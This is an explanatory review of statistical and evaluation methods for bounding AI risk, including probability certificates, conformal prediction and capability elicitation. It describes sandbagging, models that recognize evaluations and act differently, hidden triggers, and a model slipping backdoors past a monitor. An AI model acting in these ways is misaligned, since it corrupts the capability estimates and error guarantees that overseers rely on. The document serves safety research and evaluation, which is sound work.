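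One of the paper's main results is that, on toxic text, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method with the same budget. But that sampling method also had to be certain, so it added up the exact probabilities of the different answers it drew, and repeated answers added nothing. An ordinary confidence limit needs far fewer samples. Two violations in two samples show with 95% confidence that the violation probability is above 22%, and 29 clean samples show that it is below 10%. BEAVER's advantage is that its result for each prompt is certain, whereas 300 separate tests at 95% confidence could produce around 15 wrong results.

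Wadhwa and colleagues combine both kinds of guarantee to cover a whole distribution of prompts. For each task, they drew 300 prompts at random from a collection of 4,096 to 10,000 and applied the Clopper–Pearson formula to the number that BEAVER proved risky. For every model, at least 42% of the email prompts in the collection are risky, with 95% confidence. The paper's introduction gives this figure for all tasks, but the results support it only for email addresses. For toxic text, the lower bound ranges from 14% for Qwen3-4B to 90% for Gemma-3-12B. The true shares may be higher, because prompts that BEAVER left open count as not risky. These bounds apply only to the collection, which the team generated from jailbreak templates, and not to real users' prompts.

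### Proving that a model is unsafe

BEAVER bounds the violation probability from above and below. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds it only from below, which lets the method search for violations directly. The method explores part of the same kind of tree and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. This sum is a sound lower bound because the unexplored part can only add to it.

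The method decides where to look by comparing the model's internal values for harmful and harmless answers. It then favors probable branches whose internal values resemble those of the harmful answers. This is a crude use of interpretability, and a mistake here makes the bound weaker but not false, as in the proofs by Gross and colleagues.

Nazeri and colleagues tested models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on answers of up to 128 tokens. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens per method, ordinary sampling found no violations. In one test on Llama-3.2-3B, their method proved that the probability of a harmful answer was at least 4 in 10 million, while the Clopper–Pearson upper limit from the samples was about 5%. The true value could be anywhere in that range, which spans a factor of about 100,000. In a similar test on Phi-4, the lower bound was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. In several tests, the oracle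 was a short keyword list, so some answers counted as harmful just for naming a widely used software package.

A lower bound above zero proves that the model can produce an answer the oracle rejects, but a bound of zero doesn't prove that the model is safe, however long the search lasted. Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with their own implementation of the search on 50 prompts per task. On toxic text from Gemma-3-12B, BEAVER proved 47 prompts risky and the search proved 20. As expected, the search proved no prompts safe on any task. The comparison used the 10% threshold, which doesn't suit a method designed to find much rarer violations.

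### Estimates without a guarantee

Other methods can put a number on much rarer violations, but the number is an estimate and may be too low. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They change the model's internal values to make harmful answers more common, generate answers from this unsafe version, and correct for the change. If the original model gives answer *x* the probability *p*(*x*) and the unsafe version gives it *q*(*x*), the estimate from *k* answers is

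(1/*k*) Σ *h*(*xᵢ*) *p*(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*),

where *h* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. An answer that the unsafe version writes 1,000 times as often as the original counts for only a thousandth.

The method roughly matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Its estimates are correct on average, but a single one can be far too low if the original model has a kind of harmful answer that the unsafe version rarely writes. The smallest estimates are also hard to check, because 10,000 ordinary samples are too few to confirm a probability like 10⁻¹². The method requires the model's weights and a reliable judge. The tests covered only single questions to models that don't reason before answering.

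The same experiments show how little a result for one prompt reveals about similar prompts. Another model reworded each request in 25 ways that were not meant as jailbreaks. Rewording one request raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A tight bound for the original wording would still be true, but it would be of little use to a developer who can't control how users phrase their questions.

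Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study rare inputs instead of rare answers. In their setup, the prompt is random and the model always picks its most probable next token. They used small transformers with one, two or four layers and looked for tokens that the model outputs for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion prompts. To measure the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random prompts. The estimation methods could run the model only 65,536 times.

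Importance sampling worked best, but it requires finding prompts that cause the rare output. Wu and Hilton also tried methods that avoid this search by extrapolating from the model's internal values. One splits the values from each run into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This assumes the two parts are independent. The method did better than plain sampling.

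Wu and Hilton still consider extrapolation promising because the search is sometimes hopeless. For example, a model could compute a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is practically impossible, but one can estimate the probability of that hash by assuming that the hashes behave randomly. A hidden trigger in the model could violate this assumption.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) continue this work on the same kind of small model. They found that search methods often estimate the probability of the rarest outputs as exactly zero, while the method that recombines parts tends to overestimate it. Their own method splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. For instance, a one-in-a-billion event can be split into nine steps that each have a one-in-ten probability. This method was more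 accurate on the one-layer and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, the recombining method could do better because its errors were usually overestimates.

Splitting a rare event into steps can also work without the model's weights. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used this method, with as few as 200 queries, to estimate the probability of excessively long output from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their prompts were strings of tokens picked by a mathematical formula, and they warn that the resulting probabilities are not estimates of how often the behavior occurs in real use.

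In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small set of test queries to forecast how likely the most dangerous query in a much larger set is to produce an unwanted behavior. They measure this probability for each test query, fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities and extend it. On this curve, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, if the highest probability is 10⁻⁸ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁶ among 1,000, the exponent shrinks by a quarter with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is 10⁻⁴·⁵ for 10,000 queries and about 10⁻³·⁴ for 100,000.

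Tests on Claude models used 900 queries requesting dangerous chemical and biological information to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output among 90,000 such queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all settings for this kind of forecast, 34% were too low. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which is quick to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same information.

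The forecasts assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution and that the curve continues beyond the data. Either assumption can fail when attackers change their approach or a model has a hidden trigger. If no test query contains the trigger, the curve will not reflect its effect.

### From 32 tokens to thousands

Exact bounds work for short answers because a manageable number of branches can hold most of the probability. Suppose a model gives each token it picks a probability of 90%. A typical 32-token answer then has a probability of 3.4%, far above a tolerance of 0.1%. For a 1,000-token answer, the probability is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶. BEAVER would never reach a complete answer, so nearly all acceptable answers would remain unchecked and the upper bound on the probability of a violation would stay close to 1. Even with 99% per token, a 10,000-token answer would have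 a probability of only 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

Agents routinely write this much, and they also read tool output as they go. The model's probabilities don't cover what a website or another program will return, so a tree of everything an agent might do would also need bounds on those responses.

One compromise is to sample the long part of a response and bound only the short part that follows. Wadhwa and colleagues did this with two models that write out their reasoning before answering. They generated 50 pieces of reasoning for each of 10 prompts per task, and used BEAVER on the answers that could follow each one. In 164 cases, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking had drafted code in its reasoning that passed the security check. In 80 of these, the team used BEAVER to prove that the final answer had more than a 10% chance of failing it. In the cases they inspected, the draft had stopped before the insecure line. Each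 bound is exact, but it holds only for the sampled reasoning that came before the answer.

A developer could also bound the probability that an agent's next command matches a forbidden pattern, given everything the agent has read and written so far. That bound would cover only one step, but the risk builds up over many. Sampling complete runs avoids this problem. If an agent performs one task 3,000 times in identical, isolated environments without a violation, the violation probability for that task is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. But each run may take hours, and the bound doesn't apply to a different task or environment.

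## What does conformal prediction guarantee, and when does the guarantee fail?

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee for a new, unseen prompt, whereas a bound on the answers to one prompt covers only that prompt. It turns a model's output into a set of possible answers and guarantees that the set contains a correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%, called the coverage. The method works with any model and doesn't need the weights. It needs past cases with known correct answers, and the new case has to come from the same source as those.

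### From shuffled cases to a guarantee

The most common version, split conformal prediction, starts with a trained model and *n* calibration cases that played no part in its training. Campos, Farinhas and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing*, describe the steps:

1. Choose a score for how badly an answer fits a question. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gives the answer.
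2. Calculate the score of the correct answer in each calibration case.
3. Sort these scores and use the *k*-th smallest as the threshold, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and α is the acceptable error rate.
4. For a new question, output every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 99 calibration cases and an error rate of 10%, *k* is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.7, the set for a new question contains every answer the model gives a probability of at least 30%.

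The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that shuffling the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one fixed source meet this condition. When the score of the new question's correct answer is ranked with the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places if there are no ties. The correct answer is in the set exactly when its score is among the 90 smallest, which happens with probability 90/100. For other values of *n* and α, rounding *k* up can raise the coverage slightly, but without ties the coverage never exceeds 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1), which is 91% here.

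This argument doesn't require the model to be any good. A poor model simply produces larger sets or less informative ones.

The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new cases. For a particular set of 99 cases, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. With 1,000 cases, which Campos and colleagues consider reasonable for most purposes, it typically differs by about one point.

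Low error rates need many more cases. With 99 cases and any α below 1%, *k* is 100, but there are only 99 scores. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) sets the threshold to infinity in this situation, so the set contains every possible answer and the guarantee is vacuous. An error rate of one in a million needs at least 999,999 labeled cases. Even with 999,999, the true error rate would be above one in a million for about 37% of calibration sets, because the guarantee only limits the average across calibration sets. For 95% confidence that the true rate is below one in a million, the binomial bound again needs about 3 million cases without an error.

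### Sets with hundreds of tokens

Prediction sets can have the promised coverage and still be too large to be useful. In *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Kotla and Kotla (2025) used Gemma-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, to predict the first token of the answer to reading-comprehension questions. Each set adds tokens, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reaches a threshold, which was calibrated on 3,000 questions to be 98.47%. On 2,000 other questions, the sets had 91.2% coverage for a target of 90%, but they contained 847 tokens on average, with a median of 612.

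Kotla and Kotla reduced the average to 4.3 tokens, with 89.7% coverage, by making two changes. First, they removed about 200,000 tokens that had never received a noticeable probability in a separate sample. This barely lowers coverage as long as the correct token is almost never one of them. Second, they sharpened the probabilities, making likely tokens even more likely. This step is more doubtful because they chose the amount of sharpening on the calibration data, while the proof requires a score that doesn't depend on those data. With sharpening alone, coverage was only 76.4%. The theorem guarantees about 90% for any score chosen in advance, so a shortfall this large suggests a mistake in the implementation.

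### Errors that come in degrees

Coverage counts an answer as either right or wrong, but some errors are a matter of degree. For example, a program that marks growths in images of the gut may miss part of one. In *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues extend the method to a loss, a number that measures how bad an output is. The loss must have a maximum, *B*, and must never increase when the system becomes more cautious. Let *R* be the average loss on the *n* calibration cases. The procedure picks the least cautious setting for which

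(*nR* + *B*)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α.

The extra *B* allows for the new case, whose loss is unknown but at most *B*. If the cases are exchangeable, the expected loss on the new case is at most α. In the growth-marking example, the loss is the missed share of the growth, so *B* is 1. With 1,000 calibration images and a target of 10%, the average calibration loss can be at most 9.91%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the loss on new images averaged 9.87%.

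A content filter fits this scheme well. The loss is 1 if a harmful answer gets through and 0 otherwise, and making the filter stricter never lets more harmful answers through. An agent may not fit, because stopping it early usually prevents harm but could cause harm if it is halfway through moving a database.

The guarantee can fail completely if more caution can increase the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct an example in which the expected loss is almost *B*, whatever the target. They fix this by assigning each setting the highest loss that occurs at that setting or any more cautious one. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead relies on stability, which roughly means that adding one case hardly changes the setting the procedure picks.

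### From single tokens to whole answers

Nobody can score every text that a language model might write, so Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, build the prediction set by sampling answers. They discard answers that seem poor or too similar to earlier ones, and stop sampling when a confidence score for the set is high enough. They calibrate the thresholds for quality, similarity and confidence by trying many combinations on past prompts and keeping those with few enough failures to pass a binomial test.

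The guarantee involves two probabilities. For example, there may be at least a 95% chance that the calibration data lead to thresholds that give at least 90% of new prompts a set containing an acceptable answer. The proof assumes that all prompts are independent draws from the same source, which is a stricter condition than exchangeability.

If each sample had a 30% chance of being acceptable, seven samples would be enough for a 90% chance that at least one is. Quach and colleagues allowed up to 20, and their procedure abstains if no combination of thresholds passes the test. They tried it on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, and the average error rate never exceeded the target. But the guarantee requires only one acceptable answer per set, so the other X-ray reports may describe diseases the patient doesn't have, and a doctor would still have to find the right one.

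*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani et al., 2025) handles difficult prompts by adding an "everything else" label, which stands for all answers that the model has not produced. A set with this label always counts as covering the correct answer, but it is vacuous. To decide when to include the label, the method estimates the chance that the correct answer has not yet been sampled. The estimate is the share of samples whose answer appeared only once, such as 20% for 2 out of 10 samples. A bad estimate can make more sets vacuous, but it doesn't invalidate the coverage guarantee.

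The team added the same label to Quach and colleagues' method, then compared the two methods using the same average number of samples for each.

| Task | Target coverage | Coverage, Noorani and colleagues | Vacuous sets, Noorani and colleagues | Vacuous sets, Quach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying geometric shapes | 60% | 61% | 7% | 40% |
| Math word problems (GSM8K) | 95% | 95% | 16% | 70% |
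| Reasoning about dates | 70% | 71% | 25% | 32% |

Another approach is to produce a single answer and delete its doubtful parts. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) builds on earlier work that splits an answer into claims, scores the confidence in each and removes those below a threshold. Each calibration answer has a lowest threshold that removes all its false claims. If the threshold is set high enough for 90% of the calibration answers, with the usual small correction, at least 90% of new answers will have no false claims left after filtering.

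Deleting claims to meet a guarantee can remove most of an answer. When GPT-3.5-Turbo answered a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee required deleting nearly everything, while a 63% guarantee kept almost the whole answer. Cherian and colleagues therefore adjust the guaranteed probability for each question, aiming to keep at least 70% of the claims. On medical questions, these probabilities ranged from 50% to 85%. GPT-3.5-Turbo also labeled the calibration claims by comparing them with reference answers, so the guarantee covers claims that the model would label as supported, which may still be false.

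Researchers can also use conformal methods to choose which model answers a question. Uddin and Bauer (2026), in *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, send a question to Mixtral-8x7B if a small classifier predicts that the model can handle it, and otherwise to GPT-4, which costs 24.5 times as much. They calibrate the classifier's threshold with the binomial bound, which limits the failure rate among questions sent to the cheaper model. The method met failure-rate targets from 5% to 50% at the stated confidence level, while a threshold tuned without such a guarantee exceeded the limit on math problems.

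### What an average can hide

Statisticians call a guarantee marginal if it holds on average over all cases, and conditional if it holds for a particular kind of case. Standard conformal prediction gives only a marginal guarantee. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose forecasts have 95% coverage overall but are wrong for every patient under 25. This is possible if few patients are that young and the forecasts for older patients are right more than 95% of the time. Similarly, a chatbot with 90% coverage could fail on every question about a topic that makes up a tenth of its traffic.

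Cherian and colleagues found a milder version of this in short biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia articles. They allowed up to three false claims per biography. When they used a single threshold for everyone, the error rate varied with how often people viewed the article. Their conditional method kept the error rate near the target at every level of popularity by deleting more claims about obscure people and fewer about famous ones.

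The simplest conditional method calibrates a separate threshold for each group. Every group then needs its own cases, so an error rate of 1% in each of 20 groups requires at least 1,980 cases in total. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) uses this approach to filter claims. If groups overlap, such as "questions about children" and "questions about drug doses", the threshold can instead depend on several features of the question at once. Cherian and colleagues use this method, and their guarantee holds for each group they specify.

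No method can give a useful coverage guarantee for every individual input without further assumptions. When inputs vary continuously, so that no exact input has a positive probability of recurring, such a guarantee for numerical predictions makes the average prediction interval infinitely wide. The correct answers might behave differently at exactly one input, and no amount of data from other inputs can rule this out.

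Barber and colleagues also studied a weaker goal, an error rate of at most α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of all cases. Lowering the overall error rate to αδ achieves this, because even if all the errors fell in one such group, its error rate would be at most α. For α = 5% and δ = 10%, the overall error rate would have to be 0.5%. They proved that, without assumptions about the data, no method does substantially better than this crude solution.

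Protecting small groups that nobody has listed beforehand requires a lot of labeled data. To keep the error rate below 1% in every group that makes up at least one in 10,000 queries, a developer would need an overall error rate of one in a million, which requires about a million labeled cases.

### When new cases differ from old ones

Exchangeability fails if a model's users or their questions change after calibration. Campos and colleagues describe a bound on the lost coverage. If swapping the new case with any calibration case changes the probability of any event by at most 5 percentage points, a 90% guarantee still gives at least 85% coverage. But no one can measure this change in probability for cases that haven't happened yet, and if it could be as large as 90 points, the guaranteed coverage falls to 0%.

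Weighting the calibration cases can correct for a change in the mix of questions. If long questions make up 20% of the calibration cases but 50% of real use, each long case counts 2.5 times and each short one 0.625 times. This assumes that someone knows or can estimate the new mix, and that each kind of question is as difficult as before. Weighting also can't help with a kind of question that never appeared in calibration, since there are no cases to give more weight.

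Online adaptation avoids these assumptions by adjusting the sets after each case. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, update a working error rate, which determines the current threshold:

new rate = old rate + γ(α − *e*),

where *e* is 1 if the set missed the correct answer and 0 otherwise. With α = 10% and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.9 percentage points, which makes the next sets larger, and each success raises it by 0.1 points. The working rate can't fall below −1%, because once it is below zero, the sets contain everything and can't miss.

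The number of misses therefore has a limit, even if an opponent chooses every case. After 1,000 cases with *m* misses, the working rate has changed by 0.1 × (1,000 − *m*) − 0.9*m* = 100 − *m* percentage points. If the rate started at 10%, it can have fallen by at most 11 points, so *m* is at most 111.

However, the opponent can also choose which cases are the 111 misses. A system could achieve 90% long-run coverage by returning every possible answer nine times out of ten and nothing the tenth time. The method also requires someone to find out the correct answer after each case, when a mistake may already have caused harm. *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (2025) discusses how protection against an opponent can make the sets larger on average when the data are exchangeable.

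### Adversarial users

A user who tries to make the system fail breaks exchangeability. One defense applies randomized smoothing to the score, which limits how far a small change to the input can shift the score. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) explains that raising the threshold by that limit keeps the correct answer in the set whenever it would have been there without the attack.

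*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) extends this protection to attackers who tamper with the calibration data. The guarantee is still marginal. Estimating the smoothed score takes many noisy copies of each input, but *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) needs only one.

All these methods assume that the attacker starts with a clean input, exchangeable with the calibration inputs, and changes it by no more than a fixed amount. Like the certificates for small changes to a prompt, they don't cover a jailbreak written from scratch.

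An attacker may be able to lower coverage without changing the question. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), Hu and Su calibrated prediction sets for four open-weight models, each answering multiple-choice questions on its own. They then showed the models answers that supposedly came from other agents. When those agents all gave the same wrong answer, coverage fell from 90% to 74%. For a predictor that combined the four models, coverage was 76% overall but fell from 87% to 47% on a group of low-confidence questions.

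Weighting can't fix this because the questions are the same, so every weight is 1. One could treat the other agents' messages as part of the input, but weighting would then require a stable mix of messages, which an attacker can change at any time. Setting a separate threshold for each model left three of the four models well below target, at 61%, 72% and 74%. Hu and Su restored 90% coverage by calibrating on cases that included the misleading messages, but this requires anticipating the attack. Their calibration also increased the average set from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options, so it excluded fewer than one option on average.

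### Models that recognize a test

Calibration also assumes that the model behaves the same way in calibration as in real use, which may not be true of a model that can tell the two apart. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 open-weight models and found that 24 could recognize evaluations better than chance, though even the best did so only moderately well. How the team framed harmful requests had a statistically significant effect on compliance in 21 of 140 comparisons, in some cases raising it by as much as 30 percentage points.

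For conformal prediction, such a difference is another kind of distribution shift, and weighting again helps little. If every calibration case contains a clue that it is a test and no real case does, then no calibration case resembles real use. A model that deliberately hides its behavior during calibration could make the error rate in deployment arbitrarily high.

One possible fix is to make calibration cases more like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) measured signs of test awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. In simulated deployments, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in actual use, much closer than the rates in traditional evaluations. This is encouraging, but similar rates of test awareness don't make simulated cases exchangeable with real ones.

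A developer could also calibrate on a random sample of real conversations and label them afterwards. This removes the difference between test and deployment data, but the developer has to release the model first. The sample may also miss a rare trigger, and the guarantee applies only as long as new conversations are similar to the sampled ones.

### Error rates at frontier scale

Conformal methods work on frontier models without modification, unlike verifiers that work through a model's weights. Calibrating on 1,000 cases takes 1,000 model runs, or a few times that if the score depends on repeated samples. A score based on how often an answer appears among the samples doesn't require token probabilities, which a provider may not disclose. Labeling the cases takes the most effort. A person can check a trivia answer in seconds, but an expert may need hours to decide whether a large software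 change is safe. An automatic judge reduces this work, but the guarantee then covers only the judge's verdicts.

Conformal prediction can be worth using for a routine task with a steady stream of similar cases. A company could use it to decide which invoices a model may process alone and which need a human check, and recalibrate every month. The company would get a meaningful limit on the error rate without knowing anything about how the model works.

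The guarantee doesn't limit how bad an individual error can be. The proof uses only the rank of the new score, so the 10% of cases beyond the threshold can exceed it by any amount. Risk control can account for severity, but only by including the worst possible loss, *B*, in the formula. Suppose an ordinary error counts as 1 and a catastrophe as 1,000,000. Even a lenient limit, an expected loss of 1 per case, then requires *B*/(*n* + 1) to be at most 1, so *n*, the number of calibration cases, must be at least 999,999. That limit would still allow an average of one catastrophe per million cases.

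## Can capability tests set a ceiling on what a model could do?

A ceiling on a model's ability can limit the damage from a single mistake, unlike a limit on how often it makes mistakes. If a model fails at a dangerous task even after people have pushed it to its best performance, neither its intentions nor its users' intentions matter for that task. Researchers call this an inability argument.

Elicitation means getting that best performance out of a model through prompting, tools or extra training. A single success proves that a model can do a task, but a failure is harder to interpret because the model may lack the ability, the testers may have used a poor prompt, or the model may be sandbagging (underperforming on purpose).

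### Four steps from a test to a ceiling

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* breaks the argument into four steps. In one example, a company has a model write code and worries that the model might insert hidden flaws, called backdoors.

1. Choose a risk metric. Here it is the number of backdoors the model inserts over the whole deployment.
2. Build a proxy task, which resembles the dangerous task or contains easier parts of it. The model gets programming problems and tries to slip backdoors past a monitor.
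3. Elicit the model's best performance. A red team, people who play the attacker, looks for prompts that produce the most promising attacks.
4. Extrapolate. Researchers use the results to make a cautious estimate of the number of backdoors in the real deployment.

No theorem connects these steps, so the result is a reasoned estimate, not a sound bound like a verifier's. Each step can fail separately. For example, the elicitation could be perfect but the proxy task could leave out a route to the same harm. A model that fails every test of finding software flaws might still get into a company's network by tricking an employee into revealing a password.

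### What people could do and what the model might do

Elicitation can stand in for two threats. The first is a person who misuses the model, for instance by giving it better tools or training it further. Whether a test covers this threat depends on how the testers' skill and effort compare with those of the people likely to misuse the model. Redwood Research gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and more skilled than all the lone terrorists likely to try. If someone publishes a better method, the red team can use it too.

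This comparison doesn't hold when a developer publishes a model's weights. No red team can match everything that researchers will invent over the following years, and the developer can't take the model back. If the model stays on the developer's own servers, they can repeat the tests and respond to bad results.

The other threat is that something in real use may lead the model itself to do things it never did in a test. To cover this, testers need a version of the model that performs at least as well in the test as the real one would in deployment. The tested version might fall short because it sandbags, or deliberately underperforms. Safety training can also leave a model reluctant to do harmful tasks, and a model that has learned to imitate people may do worse than it could with its own methods.

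Developers often start with a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions without refusing. This training probably removes a general reluctance to do harm, because that reluctance would show up in many of the training tasks. But sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) on only a few important tasks might never show up in training. A developer who can't rule it out has to fine-tune (further train) the model on the dangerous task itself.

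### What fine-tuning has to get right

Fine-tuning gives a ceiling only if the training tasks resemble the test tasks closely enough that a model sandbagging on the test would also sandbag in training. Redwood Research describes a developer who randomly splits ten dangerous tasks into a training set of five and a test set of five. If the model sandbags on only one of the ten, there is a 50% chance that this task is in the test set, so the model is never trained on it. Models may also be able to distinguish a person's demonstrations from their own writing, so good imitation during training doesn't guarantee good performance afterwards.

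Making the two sets more alike can cause the opposite error, because training may teach the model something it couldn't do before. The measured ability is then too high, which is safe for a ceiling but can make the ceiling too high to be useful. Redwood Research suggests that even GPT-2 could probably learn to misbehave whenever the date 2024 appears in its prompt. If it succeeded after training on that exact task, we would learn little about what it could have done without the training.

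Training also has to penalize poor performance, which requires someone to recognize it. A grader who can't tell a mediocre answer from an excellent one will reward both. Graders can partly make up for this by taking longer, for example by spending a week on something a model did in five minutes. Human demonstrations can also fall short, because a model's best strategy may not be a human one. On one set of research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did, so training them to work like the experts could lower their performance.

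Even when sandbagging lowers a model's reward, training may not remove it. If a model sandbags on one in 1,000 training tasks, fixing this raises its average score by at most 0.1 percentage points, and training may be too imprecise to pick up such a small gain. Sandbagging may still be easy to remove, because it requires an extra step of reasoning, such as "this is a test, so I should do badly". Deleting that step is a simple change, and a few examples may be enough.

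Another weakness of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's better attempts, is that it can't reinforce an approach the model never tries. A model may never try an effective approach because it deliberately avoids it or because it is too unlikely to come up with it. People can help by suggesting approaches and checking that the model follows them, but only if they know which approaches would work.

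### Password-locked models

Researchers can check these premises on models whose hidden ability they already know. For *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models with about 7 billion parameters to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the full performance without using the password.

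With high-quality demonstrations, mostly written by GPT-4 or taken from reference answers, recovery was usually quick:

| Task | Problems in the data set | Recovery from demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Nearly complete, from a handful |
| Competition mathematics | 12,500 | Nearly complete, from a handful |
| Explaining flaws in code | 3,726 | Fast at first, but well short of complete |
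| Multiple-choice questions | 15,439 | Nearly complete, from a few hundred |

On the tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Demonstrations in one subject tended to recover hidden performance in others, even when each subject had its own password. This suggests a tester may not need examples of every dangerous task. But demonstrations on a task where performance had never been hidden were not very effective.

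The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the examples came from Llama-7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama-7B but often remained far below their true ability, no matter how many examples were used. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which elicited dangerous abilities by training on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. The same problem would arise for any model that is better at a task than everyone who could demonstrate it.

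The team also tried to recover performance without demonstrations, by scoring the model's own answers. In one method, the model produced 640 answers in each of 50 rounds and was trained on the best 64 from each round. This recovered most of the performance on code and on explaining flaws. It worked poorly in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a 1-billion-parameter model that rarely solved a problem and so produced few good answers to reward. When the locked model produced random tokens instead, it didn't improve at all.

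These models were small, and their training made the hidden skill unusually easy to recover. In a toy experiment, models locked from the start of their training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to recover the skill as models locked afterwards. The experiments also left out models built to resist elicitation. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes newer test models that keep withholding answers under several kinds of prompting and some kinds of further training.

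### A contest between hiders and testers

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the testers had to work out which models were hiding capabilities, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues already knew. A red team at the UK government's AI Security Institute prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on certain tests. The other three did not, but two of them had odd habits that might look suspicious, such as switching languages mid-answer. A blue team of three or four people then estimated how likely each model was to be sandbagging.

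The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and look for signs of deception in the models' internal values. It then had another 80 person-hours, during which it could also train the models. To classify a model correctly, the team had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for a sandbagging model and at 50% or less for an honest one.

| Model | Sandbagging? | Estimate without training | Estimate with training |
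|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes, on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes, on one task | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

The blue team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second, while coin flips would get two and a half right on average. After the first phase, the team declared Cedar the only model fit to deploy. Yew, the model it suspected most, was a copy of the small honest model the team used for comparison, padded to look larger. The team expected a model of Yew's apparent size to do better and mistook its ordinary weakness for sandbagging.

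Redwood Research had argued that sandbagging may be detectable from an odd pattern of results, such as failing easy problems while solving hard ones. Cedar made the kinds of mistakes a weaker model makes, so its results looked normal. The internal signs of deception pointed to Cedar, but they also produced false alarms on other models, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

Training worked much better. Fine-tuning Cedar on one correct answer raised its scores to at least the level the red team had measured with the password. The blue team ran out of time before it could try this on the task where Oak was sandbagging, but later analysis showed that the same training would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

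Oak had been hiding only about 13 points, so training must have produced the rest of the gain by improving its performance in other ways. Training also raised the scores of some honest models. In tic-tac-toe, where the opponent always made the same moves, a model could win just by repeating the demonstrated game. Such gains make it hard to tell which models were sandbagging, but a developer doesn't need to know that to set a ceiling. The developer can take the highest score after training and assume the model can reach it.

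Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend training on examples of the tested task itself. The alternatives worked much less well. Training the models not to refuse requests recovered none of the lost performance, and training on other tasks helped with Cedar's broad sandbagging but not with Oak's narrow kind. The recommendation rests on only ten models, including those from a practice round, and one blue team. Models with built-in passwords may also be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags for its own reasons.

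### Does recognizing a test change the result?

A model has to recognize a test before it can sandbag selectively. The ability to recognize tests, called evaluation awareness, is now common. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found it in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) takes its figures from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which Anthropic reports its tests of the model. Investigators examined the model's internal values during audits, and a judge scored whether the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The judge found this in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. There is little in the card, cheema objects, about whether the model behaved better or worse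 as a result, or by how much.

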